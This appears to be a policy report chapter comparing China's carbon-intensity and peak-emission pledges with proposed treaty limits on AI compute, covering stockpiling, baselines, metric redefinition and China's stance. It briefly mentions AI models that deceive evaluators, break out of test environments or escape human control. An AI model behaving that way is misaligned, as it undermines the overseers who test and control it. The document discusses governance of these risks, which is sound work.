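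So far, the new coal plants have not produced a matching rise in emissions. In 2025, China added more coal capacity than in any year for a decade, but its coal-fired generation fell. Carbon Brief's *New coal plants hit 10 year global high in 2025* notes sharp drops in coal-fired output in both China and India, which together built 95 percent of the world's new coal plants. But emissions grew faster in the early 2020s than before the pandemic. Myllyvirta attributes this to a surge in energy use during and after China's "zero-Covid" lockdowns, and to the expansion of coal power and of factories that make chemicals from fossil fuels.

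Overbuilding would matter more under a limit on installed compute than under a limit on emissions. An idle coal plant adds almost nothing to national emissions, but a data center running at half load would count in full because the limit applies to capacity.

### Whether China's emissions have peaked

China's emissions have probably levelled off and may have peaked. Myllyvirta (2026), in *China's quarterly CO2 falls 3% in largest drop since Covid*, estimates that they fell by 3.1 percent in the third quarter of 2026 from a year earlier. They had risen by 2 percent in the first quarter and fallen by 1 percent in the second, so they were down 0.5 percent for the year to date. He dates the start of the plateau to March 2024.

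The Global Carbon Budget, a yearly accounting by an international group of scientists, also projects that China's fossil emissions will fall in 2026, by 0.9 percent. But *Nation's CO2 emissions set to decline as clean energy lead grows* (People's Daily, 2026) reports that this drop follows two years of slow growth, not a plateau. When changes are this small, whether emissions rose or fell can depend on which emissions are counted. *China's CO2 emissions have now been 'flat or falling' for 21 months* (Myllyvirta, 2026) found that emissions from fossil fuels rose by 0.1 percent in 2025, and that total emissions fell by 0.3 percent only because China made less cement.

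The war in Iran caused part of the fall in 2026 by disrupting oil shipments through the Strait of Hormuz. China's oil use dropped by 9 percent in the second quarter and 4 percent in the third. In Arab News' *China sees fastest emissions drop since COVID-19 due to Mideast war* (2026), Myllyvirta expects oil use to rebound somewhat if prices fall, but thinks it had very likely peaked before the war. Pierre Friedlingstein, who directs the Global Carbon Budget, is more cautious, saying in ABC Color's *Las renovables y la guerra de Irán impulsan una caída* (2026) that a reduction driven partly by geopolitical crises is not a sustainable solution. The same article reports that China's coal emissions are projected to rise 0.3 percent for the year.

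Other causes should last longer. In the third quarter, generation from solar, wind and nuclear plants grew by more than twice as much as electricity demand. Electric vehicles made up 67 percent of passenger car sales in September and half of heavy truck sales. Construction was also shrinking, which reduced the output of steel and cement. The main threats to the plateau are faster growth in energy demand and a grid that wastes wind and solar power. This waste caused emissions to rise in the first quarter, and the government has since allowed some provinces to waste more.

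Myllyvirta credits cheap clean energy more than the peak pledge. He describes a strategy of expanding clean technology and lowering its cost, with few restrictions on fossil fuels. Myllyvirta and Schäpe find the same strategy in the plan for 2026 to 2030. China's record supports them, since the country has exceeded all its wind and solar targets by a wide margin but, by its own annual figures, fell well short of its carbon-intensity target for 2021 to 2025. The pledge may still have helped indirectly, because China's plans steer bank lending and permits toward favored industries, including clean energy.

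Compute has no substitute as convenient as solar power is for fossil fuels. People who buy electricity rarely care how it was generated, but people who buy AI chips want the computing itself. Better algorithms are the closest substitute, but they also make every chip more capable, and so far developers have kept buying more chips. So although China's emissions seem to have leveled off before their deadline, a government should not expect compute to do the same.

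### What deferral costs in compute

Emissions that grow by 3 percent a year rise about 1.6-fold in 15 years, while compute that grows 2.5-fold a year rises about 98-fold in five years. The table shows the level each would reach at its peak, as a multiple of its starting level.

| Years until the peak | Emissions at 3% a year | Compute at 0.2 OOM a year | Compute at 2.5-fold a year | Compute at 3.3-fold a year |
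|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.03 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 1.06 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 10.9 |
| 3 | 1.09 | 4.0 | 15.6 | 35.9 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 10 | 98 | 391 |

If compute grows 2.5-fold a year, delaying the peak by one year makes it 2.5 times as high, the same increase that a 31-year delay would cause at 3 percent annual growth. Even a two-month delay raises the peak by about 16 percent. Diplomats are used to deadlines slipping by a year or two, which does little damage in climate policy. A two-year delay in limiting compute would make the peak more than six times as high.

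Growth may well slow before a distant peak date, but a late peak would still allow a large increase in compute. If the yearly growth factor fell evenly from 2.5 in the first year to 1.5 in the fifth, compute would rise about 30-fold.

Fast growth also makes the level of the peak matter more than the climb to it. When emissions have grown by 3 percent a year for a long time, everything emitted up to the peak equals about 34 years of emissions at the peak level, so the climb accounts for much of the damage. But if a stock of chips has grown 2.5-fold a year, all the computing it did before the peak equals only about 13 months at the peak level. Nearly all the computing happens afterward, on the plateau, and its amount depends on the plateau's level. That level is therefore the most important number to include in a peak pledge for compute.

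### The rush to buy chips

A company that expects a freeze on installed compute has a good reason to buy chips early. Once the total can no longer grow, the right to run AI chips becomes scarce, and companies that already own chips hold it. If the rules allow replacement, a company could fill its allowance with cheap, older chips and later swap them for more efficient ones with the same total speed.

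Suppose the United States has 13 million H100e and agrees with China that compute will peak in two years. If the American stock grew 2.5-fold a year, it would reach 81 million by the deadline. If the deadline pushed growth up to 3.3-fold a year, the stock would reach about 142 million. The difference of about 60 million is more than thirty times China's stock at the end of 2025.

Chip production capacity would limit such a rush, especially in China. If China's stock of AI compute grew by only 46 percent a year, roughly what Huawei's planned output for 2026 would add, the American lead would widen in two years from seven to one to about 20 to one without a rush, and to about 36 to one with a rush. A later peak might appeal to a trailing power because it allows room to grow, but it could still leave that power much further behind.

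### Ways to tighten the pledge

The simplest remedy is to set a ceiling along with the date, so that growth beyond the ceiling doesn't lead to a larger allowance. Companies might still race for a bigger share of the total if their government divided it according to the chips each one held on the peak date. Basing the shares on holdings on a past date would remove that motive. A later cut should likewise be measured from a past year. If China had promised to cut emissions from their 2025 level, emitting more in 2027 would only have made its 2035 target harder to reach. Inspectors would also have to count chips from delivery, or companies could keep an uncounted reserve in warehouses.

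China's latest five-year plan includes a rule that could limit a rush to build before the peak date without setting a national ceiling. Developers of new high-emission industrial projects must first cut emissions elsewhere by at least as much as the project will emit. For compute, a regulator could require companies to retire as much capacity as they add. This would effectively freeze total capacity, so the rule's start date would become the real peak date.

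Setting an earlier peak date often limits compute more than slowing growth does. If the United States started from 13 million H100e and grew 2.5-fold a year, it would have about 203 million after three years and 81 million after two. With twofold growth, it would have 104 million after three years. An earlier date also leaves companies less time to build data centers. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites Epoch AI data in which the fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale data center is 12 months and the fastest completed build of a frontier data center took about four months. With less than four months' notice, companies could rush to fill sites already under construction but could hardly start and finish new ones.

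A limit on the cumulative total would discourage rushing, because a country could not use later what it had already used. Such a limit suits carbon dioxide, which accumulates in the atmosphere. For compute, the unit could be the H100e-year, the work of one H100e running for a year. A country with 13 million H100e and a budget of 200 million H100e-years could run 40 million H100e for five years. If its stock instead kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would exhaust the budget in just under three years and have to switch off almost 200 million H100e.

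But a cumulative limit on compute would not stop a single dangerous training run. If the same country put its 40 million H100e on one run for six months, at 40 percent of their peak speed, the run would take about 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP. That is a thousand times the compute used to train Grok 4, but only a tenth of the budget. Inspectors would also have to measure how heavily the chips were used, which is harder than counting them. A cumulative limit could supplement a ceiling but would be a poor replacement for one.

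Governments could also set separate dates, with the leader stopping first and the follower later. A follower whose compute grew 2.5-fold a year would then close a seven-to-one gap in 2.1 years. If China could manage only 46 percent growth a year, it would need more than five years.

With growth rates this uncertain, a peak date alone could leave the follower far behind the leader or well ahead of it. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year, a follower that reached parity and kept growing for one more year would have 2.5 times the leader's compute. The leader would want a guarantee against this, and the obvious one is to cap the follower at the level where the leader stopped. The follower's peak date would then matter much less.

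### How an agreement should end

A peak pledge allows growth now and commits to restraint later. Finke considers an agreement with the opposite order, which limits compute from the first day and includes a procedure for relaxing the limit. Finke assumes that China and the members of NATO adopt a cap on training compute like the one Scher and colleagues propose. The parties could then raise the cap in steps as certain conditions are met. Finke calls these "relaxation conditions" and uses "termination condition" for one that ends the agreement altogether.

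Past treaties offer little guidance on when to relax a limit. Finke examined agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the ozone layer and the climate, and found none that states the conditions under which it has achieved its purpose and should end. Most of them deal instead with a country that wants to leave early. A treaty with unlimited duration can still end. Scher and colleagues cite the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles between the United States and the Soviet Union. It had no end date, but the United States left in 2019, accusing Russia of violations.

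Finke judges each possible condition by how accurately it tracks the risk, how easily the parties can verify it, how much sovereignty it leaves them, and whether earlier treaties have used it. Accuracy counts most. A fixed end date scores high on verification and precedent but low on accuracy, because AI does not necessarily become safer to develop after five years. Progress in safety research and in society's readiness is the most accurate condition, but nobody yet knows how to define sufficient progress. Companies that want to resume larger training runs would also try to satisfy the wording of any definition rather than its purpose.

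The agreement should therefore set a term now and leave the conditions for relaxing its limits until later. It would run for five years, during which a new organization would propose the conditions, which would have to cover AI systems that escape human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions by the end of the term, they could extend the agreement by two years or terminate it. Finke borrows this design from the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members promised research first and negotiated binding limits two years later. Unlike that convention, an AI agreement would restrict development from the beginning, because AI advances too quickly to delay the limits.

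The two-year extension may be hard to get because it requires agreement, and a government that wanted the limit to lapse could reject every proposed condition and wait. It would be safer for the limit to continue by default unless the parties voted to relax it, although fewer governments might sign an agreement on those terms.

An end date can also cause a rush. Finke warns that developers who expect no renewal could spend the last part of the term preparing for larger projects, and that the parties might have to extend their restrictions to cover those preparations. Finke's assumed cap covers only training runs, so companies could also keep buying chips throughout the five years and build up a compute overhang to use once the limit ended.

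Finke would also let a country withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke has in mind a country outside the agreement that acquires enough chips to match the leading signatories and starts building data centers. It would need at least about four months to finish one, so the signatories could respond before it caught up. About 72 percent of the notice periods in a sample of 86 international agreements were longer than four months. If every country able to build frontier AI had signed, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

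## Checking whether a relative target changes anything

A country can keep to a relative limit throughout its term without buying fewer chips than it would have bought anyway. To find out whether a limit changed anything, an assessor has to check whether it was stricter than business as usual, whether the country met it, whether officials kept measuring the same thing, and whether the target caused the result. China has had intensity targets of some kind since 2006, long enough to try all four checks. Each one reveals a problem that a limit on compute would share.

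### Did the target depart from business as usual?

When China promised in 2009 to cut carbon intensity by 40 to 45 percent by 2020, critics replied that this would happen anyway. Michael Levi of the Council on Foreign Relations made the fullest case in *Assessing China's Carbon-Cutting Proposal*. He calculated how far intensity would fall under each of the main forecasts and concluded that the pledge was "highly unlikely to lead to additional emissions cuts".

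The table gives his figures and the extra effort each one implies. If intensity was going to fall by 40 percent anyway, emissions per dollar would end at 0.60 of their 2005 level. A 45 percent cut brings them to 0.55, so it requires emissions about 8 percent below the forecast.

| Forecast | Expected fall in intensity, 2005–2020 | Extra cut in emissions under a 40% target | Extra cut under a 45% target |
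|---|---|---|---|
| US Energy Information Administration, 2008 | 39% | 2% | 10% |
| US Energy Information Administration, 2009 | 46% | None | None |
| International Energy Agency (IEA), 2009 | 40% | None | 8% |
| China's Energy Research Institute, 2009 | 44% | None | 2% |
| Renmin University, 2009 | 33% | 10% | 18% |

The same pledge requires either no cut or a cut of almost a fifth, depending on the row. Renmin University's researchers expected a smaller fall mostly because they assumed slower economic growth, which leaves a country with fewer new and efficient factories. The American agency's two forecasts, published a year apart, differ by seven points. Levi thinks new Chinese policies explain at least part of that change. An assessor using the 2008 forecast would have credited the pledge with cuts that the 2009 forecast included as business as usual.

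Chandler and Wang objected to this method, which they said "rewards sloth and penalizes responsibility". The IEA's forecast assumed that China would continue its policy of forcing down energy use per unit of GDP, but that policy was due to expire in 2010 and many provinces wanted to weaken it. The IEA also counted the European Union's 2020 commitments as business as usual, because the EU had already adopted them, but left out an American climate bill that Congress had not passed. A government therefore got full credit for its pledge if it had waited to act, but none if it had acted before the talks.

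The two sides disagreed less about the facts than about which policies to credit China for. Levi accepted that China's recent policies were important, and Chandler and Wang accepted that the IEA had explained its method clearly. Anyone judging China's overall effort should use a baseline without the recent policies. A negotiator deciding what to offer in return for the pledge should consider only what the pledge adds, which is closer to Levi's approach. But Levi's answer holds only if the existing policies would have continued without the pledge, and Chandler and Wang had good reasons to doubt that.

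An analysis on VoxEU, a site where economists discuss policy, used past trends instead of policy assumptions. It estimated the income elasticity of carbon intensity, which is the percentage change in intensity that goes with a 1 percent rise in income per person. From 1988 to 2008 China's elasticity was about −0.5. If that continued, intensity would fall by 41 percent by 2020, close to a 42.5 percent cut, and the target would require almost nothing. But since 2004 the elasticity had been only about −0.3, and South Korea's, at similar incomes, was −0.25. At those rates intensity would fall by 27 or 23 percent, leaving 2020 emissions 26 or 33 percent above the level that a 42.5 percent cut allows. To reach that level, China would have to cut its expected emissions by about a fifth or a quarter.

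Levi also compared the pledge with what China was already trying to do, which avoids long-range forecasts. China's plan for 2006 to 2010 implied a fall in carbon intensity of about 24 percent in five years. If China achieved that, it needed only another 11 to 15 percent in each of the next two five-year periods to meet the 2020 target. The pledge therefore allowed China to reduce its carbon intensity more slowly than before. Levi conceded that some slowing was reasonable, since a government can close its small, inefficient power plants only once.

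China's less prominent goal of getting 15 percent of its energy from non-fossil sources by 2020 was probably more demanding than its intensity target, since the IEA expected only 11.9 percent. Levi calculated that closing this gap by replacing coal would avoid 380 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, about 4 percent of projected emissions. Cutting intensity by 40 percent probably required nothing beyond existing policy, and cutting it by 45 percent probably required only a little more, so most of the pledge's value lay in making it harder for China to let those policies lapse.

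Forecasts can also make a target look easier than it is. Patel reports that when China set its target of cutting carbon intensity by 18 percent from 2021 to 2025, analysts told Carbon Brief they expected a fall of 20 percent or more. By the method then in use, intensity fell by about 12 percent. An assessor should therefore test any target against several baselines, not only the most likely one.

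The target for 2026 to 2030 looks slack again. Climate Action Tracker's *China* (updated November 2026) rates the 17 percent cut as achievable without new policies. In its more cautious scenario, greenhouse gas emissions fall by 0.5 percent a year. If carbon dioxide emissions fell at the same rate and GDP grew by 4.5 percent a year, carbon intensity would fall by almost 22 percent. China's target for electricity leaves even more room. CREA's *Beyond the headline targets* (2026) calculates that a 10 percent cut in carbon dioxide per unit of power would let the sector's emissions rise by roughly 15 percent if generation grew by 5 percent a year. But Climate Action Tracker expects coal-fired generation to fall by about 3 percent by 2030.

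For compute, the easiest way to make a limit slack is to inflate the baseline with announced plans. Companies announce data centers to attract investors and reserve electricity, and they don't build all of them. Suppose the United States has 13 million H100e and, without a limit, would grow that total 2.5-fold a year, reaching 203 million after three years. If negotiators relied on announcements and assumed 3.3-fold growth, they would expect 467 million. A limit at half the expected total would sound severe, but it would allow 234 million, more than the country would have reached without it. Chip orders, factory capacity and sites under construction are better evidence of future growth than announcements.

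Negotiators would also face the dispute over existing policies, because China's business as usual depends on American export controls. If China added only Huawei's expected output, a growth-rate cap of 0.2 OOM a year would not restrain it. If the United States also sold China three million H200 chips, the Chinese stock would reach 5.8 million H100e in the first year without the cap, but only 3.0 million with it. Whether the cap restrains China therefore depends partly on American decisions, and an honest assessment would report both results.

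### Did the country meet it?

By official figures, China met or nearly met every target.

| Period | Quantity | Target | Official result | Outside estimates by the old method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–2010 | Energy use per unit of GDP | 20% cut | 19.1% | – |
| 2011–2015 | CO₂ per unit of GDP | 17% cut | About 20% | – |
| 2016–2020 | CO₂ per unit of GDP | 18% cut | 18.8% | – |
| 2005–2020 | CO₂ per unit of GDP | 40–45% cut | 48.4% | – |
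| 2021–2025 | CO₂ per unit of GDP | 18% cut | 17.7%, by a new method | 12–15% |

The results up to 2020 are the figures the government published at the time, and it may still revise them. By these figures, carbon intensity fell by 48 percent, more than China pledged in 2009. That could be because the target was easy or because the government worked hard to reach it.

It is clearer that China missed its target for 2021 to 2025, since the official yearly figures add up to a cut of only 12.4 percent. Climate Action Tracker also calculated that China missed it. Even Dialogue Earth's *China's new carbon-intensity measure has not changed its climate pledges*, in which three specialists defend the government's new method, estimates a fall of only 13 to 15 percent by the old one.

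The 5.6-point gap between a 12.4 percent cut in carbon intensity and an 18 percent cut amounts to about 800 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, because China emitted 11.2 billion tonnes from energy and industry in 2020 and its economy then grew by almost 30 percent. Outsiders could see the miss coming because China had published yearly figures. If China had published only a single result at the end of the five years, they could not have seen the miss until the deadline.

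A compute limit needs yearly figures even more, and they must be accurate enough to show a breach. Suppose China's stock grew in a year to exactly the 3.0 million H100e that a cap of 0.2 OOM would permit. With the same proportional error as in the estimates for the end of 2025, outsiders would put it between 2.4 and 4.4 million, so they could not tell full compliance from a 40 percent breach. Inspectors would have to narrow that range considerably for a yearly cap to be meaningful, although a rough count could still reveal that a country had grown three times as fast as allowed.

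### Did the measure stay the same?

When China added industrial processes to its carbon-intensity measure in early 2026, it apparently stopped counting the coal and oil that chemical plants use as raw material. A note in the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* now defines the measure as covering "energy activities and industrial production". Myllyvirta (2026), in *China's new carbon metric leaves Germany-sized gap in its emissions*, infers that these raw materials no longer count.

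Both changes improve the result for 2021 to 2025. One added cement, whose output fell by about 30 percent as construction shrank. The other excluded raw-material and other non-energy uses of fossil fuels, which rose from 7 percent of China's fossil fuel consumption in 2020 to 13 percent in 2025 as the chemical industry grew quickly.

Myllyvirta then tested whether the new scope could account for the new figure. By the old measure, emissions rose by 1,430 million tonnes between 2020 and 2025. The official 17.7 percent cut implies a rise of only 690 million. The fall in cement output accounts for about 300 million tonnes of the gap, and carbon that stays in plastics, asphalt and rubber accounts for about 100 million. After smaller corrections in the other direction, such as for increased burning of waste plastic, he gets a rise of about 1,070 million, which leaves some 380 million tonnes unexplained.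 To close the gap, chemical products would need to have stored an extra 500 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, but the recorded output of the main products accounts for only about 110 million.

He concludes that China either excludes some emissions from the new measure or fails to record them. The missing emissions most likely come from the coal-based chemical industry. When a plant turns coal into olefins, the building blocks of many plastics, about 30 percent of the carbon ends up in the product and the rest goes into the air.

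The specialists in Dialogue Earth answer that the new measure is more complete, since local governments now have to deal with cement and steel processes that no binding intensity target covered before. They add that the change cannot make China's 2030 pledge easier to meet, because China will judge that pledge by its national emissions inventories, not a yearly statistic. They also warn against calculating emissions backward from intensity figures, because statisticians revise GDP.

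The argument for wider coverage is sound, but it does not explain the 380 million tonnes. Relying on the inventories also helps less than it seems to, because they may miss some of the same emissions. Myllyvirta points out that they show chemical process emissions rising by 13 percent from 2018 to 2021, while non-energy use of fossil fuels rose by 29 percent. Climate Action Tracker agrees that the change weakens the target, but it relies on Myllyvirta's work, so it is not independent confirmation.

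The government has not published its method, so nobody outside it can settle the matter. The Standard's *China's new carbon metrics erased half of emissions growth* reported that the planning agency and the environment ministry did not immediately respond to requests for comment. China's next transparency report to the UN, due by the end of 2026, may explain the method. The government still uses the new figure. Global Times' *China makes significant progress in climate action, charts green path* gives 17.7 percent from the environment ministry's latest annual report.

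China changed its measure of energy intensity in 2023 or 2024 to exclude non-fossil energy and energy used as raw material. In 2025 total energy use rose by 3.5 percent and GDP by 5 percent, so energy use per unit of GDP fell by about 1.4 percent. The official communiqué, which uses the new measure, reports a fall of 5.1 percent. Leaving out wind and solar power is sensible if the aim is to cut emissions, but the 5.1 percent figure is not comparable with results from 2015, which used the old measure.

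The carbon figure for the same year shows a similar gap. According to CGTN (2026), China's state broadcaster, carbon intensity fell by 5 percent in 2025. With 5 percent GDP growth, that implies emissions fell very slightly. Yet the communiqué records increases in coal, oil and gas use.

Statisticians can also change a result without touching the definition. If they revise emissions in the final year by a fraction e and GDP by a fraction y, both relative to any revision of the base year, the measured ratio changes by a factor of:

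(1 + e) / (1 + y)

After an economic census, China raised its estimate of 2008 GDP by 4.4 percent. If the base-year figure had stayed the same, this would have lowered measured energy intensity by 4.2 percent, about a fifth of the cut planned for 2006 to 2010. The actual effect was smaller because statisticians revised earlier years too. Revisions can also raise measured intensity, as in 2015, when China increased its coal consumption figures for some earlier years by as much as 17 percent. For the targets of the 2000s, revisions to GDP mattered even more than revisions to energy use.

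A compute count is at least as easy to redefine, for example through the choice of number format. Chips can work faster on shorter numbers, and an H100 performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers. If a rule counts only one format, as Miotti's draft does, a developer can escape it by using another. If a rule counts every operation equally, moving a run from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers roughly doubles the count for the same hours on the same chips. A rule could avoid both problems by weighting operations by number length, so that an 8-bit operation counts as half a 16-bit one.

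The choice of number format also changes the measured gap between countries. Suppose a trailing power has 1.9 million H100e on a 16-bit rating, and half of that comes from chips with no faster mode for 8-bit numbers. On an 8-bit rating those chips count for half as much, so the total drops to about 1.4 million. Against a leader with 13 million H100e, the ratio widens from about seven to one to about nine to one, even though both countries have the same chips as before. Each side would therefore have a reason to prefer a different format.

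Moving work from training to running models resembles China's treatment of chemical feedstocks, because in both cases something that goes into the product is left out of the count. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and training then strengthens whatever worked. Much of the compute goes into the attempts, which a developer could classify as running a model. Developers can also use one model to write the training data for another. Suppose a cap allows 10²⁵ FLOP of training, and a developer uses all of it plus another 4 × 10²⁵ to generate attempts and data. Under a rule that counted only training, the developer would comply fully, even though making the model took five times the permitted compute. A better rule would count every operation whose output goes into a later model, but inspectors would need the developer's records to apply it.

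Companies can also rent capacity abroad. A cap of 0.2 OOM a year would let China add about 1.1 million H100e in the first year. If Chinese companies rented another million in foreign data centers, they would nearly double that addition, but a count of chips inside China would not change. A count by owner would also miss the rented chips. A count by user would include them, but cloud companies would have to identify and report their customers.

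Chips and training methods change too quickly for any definition to last a decade unchanged. To keep a new definition from being counted as progress, the parties could recalculate the starting level whenever they change the measure and publish both the old and new series for a few years. China published neither a method nor an old series in 2026, and outsiders could reconstruct the old figure only because the government still reports fuel consumption separately. Inspectors of a compute limit should likewise keep raw records of chips, operating hours and number formats so that anyone could recompute the total.

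### What did the target cause?

A country may meet a target, even when the way it is measured stays the same, for reasons other than its climate policy. Climate Action Tracker, for example, attributes the recent declines in China's cement and steel emissions mainly to weak demand, not to cleaner production. The fall in cement emissions alone improved the 2025 result by about 300 million tonnes, mainly because of a property slump that was not part of climate policy.

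There is better evidence that the energy target for 2006 to 2010 changed behavior. China's energy intensity had been rising since 2001 but began to fall after the central government imposed the target and local officials started closing inefficient plants, which would be expected to lower it. But a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the target's effect from the effects of everything else that changed in those years, including a world recession in 2008.

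Economists usually try to solve this with a difference-in-differences design. They compare the change among firms or provinces under a strict target with the change among similar ones under a looser target or none. If both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, the difference between their changes is the effect of the target.

In *Regulating Conglomerates*, Chen, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied this design to a program that gave energy-saving targets to about a thousand of China's largest industrial energy users from 2006. The regulated firms cut their output but did not become more energy-efficient. Many belonged to larger business groups, which moved production to affiliated firms outside the program. These shifts accounted for about 40 percent of the output that regulated firms lost, so the program saved much less energy than those firms' own figures suggested.

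Comparing provinces is harder because Beijing did not assign targets at random. For 2011 to 2015, it told Guangdong to cut carbon intensity by 19.5 percent and Qinghai by 10 percent. Guangdong was far richer and already moving toward lighter industry, so its intensity might well have fallen faster even under equal targets. A study that ignored this would wrongly attribute an existing difference to the stricter target. Comparing trends before 2011 helps, but only if nothing else afterward affected carbon intensity in rich provinces differently than in poor ones.

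Power cuts are cruder evidence that officials took the targets seriously. In the second half of 2010, as the five-year deadline approached, local governments in several provinces rationed electricity to factories to reduce energy use. Anping county, in Hebei province, also cut off homes and a hospital. China was not short of power plants or coal, so the target explains these cuts almost entirely. Total energy use may have fallen by less than metered electricity use, because many factories switched to diesel generators, which helped cause a diesel shortage that autumn.

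The energy-intensity targets explain part of the factory closures during the power cuts of 2021, but little of the household blackouts. That August, the national planning agency issued its most serious warning to nine provinces where energy intensity had risen in the first half of the year. Some of them, including Jiangsu and Yunnan, then restricted heavy industry. Homes in the northeast lost power in September mainly because the price of coal had soared while the government held down electricity prices, so many power plants lost money on every unit they sold. Guangdong had both problems, which makes it hard to say how much of the national disruption came from the targets.

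The shortages also worked against the targets. Climate Action Tracker attributes part of China's later surge in coal-plant permits to them. At an economic conference in December 2021, China's leadership exempted new renewable energy and energy used as raw material from its limits on total energy use. When officials enforce a limit through last-minute shutdowns, they create pressure to loosen it.

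An agreement to limit the growth of AI compute could get credit for a slowdown that would have happened anyway. Suppose governments had agreed at the end of 2023, after the surge in chip sales, to let quarterly additions of AI compute grow no more than threefold a year. Growth slowed to about 2.5-fold without such an agreement, so the limit would have looked like a success even though it had prevented no chip purchases. A shortage of memory chips or a loss of interest among investors could also slow growth and make a limit look effective when it wasn't.

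An agreement's effect could be easier to measure if it covered some companies before others, for example those above a size threshold. Assessors could then compare companies just above the threshold with companies just below it. They would have to watch for the transfers that Chen and colleagues found. Suppose the covered companies end up with 10 fewer units of compute than they would otherwise have had, and 4 of those units move to affiliates or rented data centers outside the rule. The true reduction is 6 units. An assessor who looked only at the covered companies would report 10, and one who used the affiliates as the comparison group would report 14.

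Data centers could repeat the events of 2010. A company near an annual limit on electricity could run its chips on on-site gas turbines, which the grid operator does not meter. Inspectors could address this by metering the power that reaches the chips from every source. A company near a limit on chips in operation could switch off a few buildings for the inspection and restart them the following week. Inspectors could address this by counting all installed chips, running or not, and by visiting on dates the company cannot predict.

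## Judging whether a trailing power would accept the limit

The claim that a trailing power would accept only relative limits means both that it would accept them and that it would refuse every other kind, including an absolute cap. Evidence for one part does not establish the other, since a country might accept several kinds of limit or none.

China accepted relative limits on its carbon emissions and later promised to cut the total, but it has accepted no international limit on quantity in AI, and its officials have criticized American calls for a slowdown. Any prediction about whether China would accept a limit on compute therefore depends on indirect evidence: what Chinese officials and advisers have said about AI in general, what China would gain or lose under each form of limit, and what other countries did when they were behind.

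### What China has said about slowing AI

On 12 September 2026, Amodei called on AI companies to slow down. Two days later, Reuters asked China's foreign ministry for its view, and the spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) reports that in a fuller answer the next day, he called for stronger safeguards to keep AI from getting out of control and said China puts equal emphasis on development and security. He also wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for global rules, and said no country or company could find solutions alone.

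The state-backed newspaper Global Times was harsher, accusing Amodei in an editorial quoted by Mint of trying to "curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". It added that shutting China out of AI innovation would increase the risk of losing control of the technology. Mint also notes, citing Bloomberg, that senior executives in China's AI industry, unlike some of their American counterparts, have generally not called for a slowdown on safety grounds.

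These replies don't show how Beijing would respond to a limit without export controls. Amodei's essay combined a slower pace with measures to preserve the American lead, including a block on chip sales to China. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that the foreign ministry had responded to this framing and not taken a position on any particular way of pacing AI. He expects Beijing to judge such proposals by their effects on competition as well as on safety.

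China's safety guidance covers several dangers that worry Amodei. A national standards committee published the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 on the day of Guo's first reply. According to Zhao, it lists AI systems that improve themselves, models that deceive their evaluators and models that break out of test environments. It also recommends that developers check safety during training. But the framework is only guidance, and it doesn't give outside evaluators the right to watch a model being trained.

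Two senior advisers again rejected a slowdown at a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December 2026. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a committee that advises the government on AI strategy, said "Development is paramount," according to The Free Press Journal. He would restrict only systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, wanted evidence and market forces to determine the pace of development. He compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules coexist with innovation, and urged mandatory reporting of incidents.

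Gao's proposal would forbid certain behavior however much compute a system used, so it resembles the capability limits that Amodei and OpenAI have proposed more than a relative limit or a compute cap. A developer could expand its data centers a hundredfold and still comply. The rule would also be hard to apply in time. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated the session, warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it. A compute limit is one answer to that problem, because inspectors can apply it before anyone knows what the model will do.

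Some Chinese scientists favor slowing down. In *Superintelligence development* (2026), an interview published by China Daily, Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, discussed the open letter calling for a temporary ban on superintelligence. He thought it better to "slow down a bit to lay a solid foundation for safety". He also argued that countries with advanced AI have a greater responsibility to prevent reckless development. This resembles the principle of differentiated responsibilities that China invokes in climate talks. Applied to compute, it would put the first and heaviest limits on the United States. Zeng does not speak for the government, and China Daily noted that the interview did not necessarily represent its own views.

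None of these statements mentions a limit on the growth of compute or suggests that China would welcome one. They do suggest that Beijing would object to a limit it saw as protecting the American lead, and that Chinese experts find it easier to support rules on dangerous behavior than rules on the pace of development.

China also wants a larger role in writing the rules. In July 2026, Xi launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, with 29 founding members that include Russia but not the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union. Hajdari (2026), in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*, describes the organization as a rival track for AI governance and finds no sign that Beijing wants to slow down. She notes that by March 2026 the best American model was only 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one on a measure Stanford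 uses. A government that thinks it is that close has little reason to stop, even if it has far fewer chips.

### The dialogue between the two governments

The United States and China now have an official channel for discussing AI, but nothing they have announced deals with the amount of compute. The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing* reported that Trump and Xi agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue at their Beijing summit in May 2026. When Xi visited Washington in September, the White House announced a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. The governments also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the American fact sheet does not define an incident.

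Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said on 10 November that he expected the next summit to advance the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he wanted the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit.

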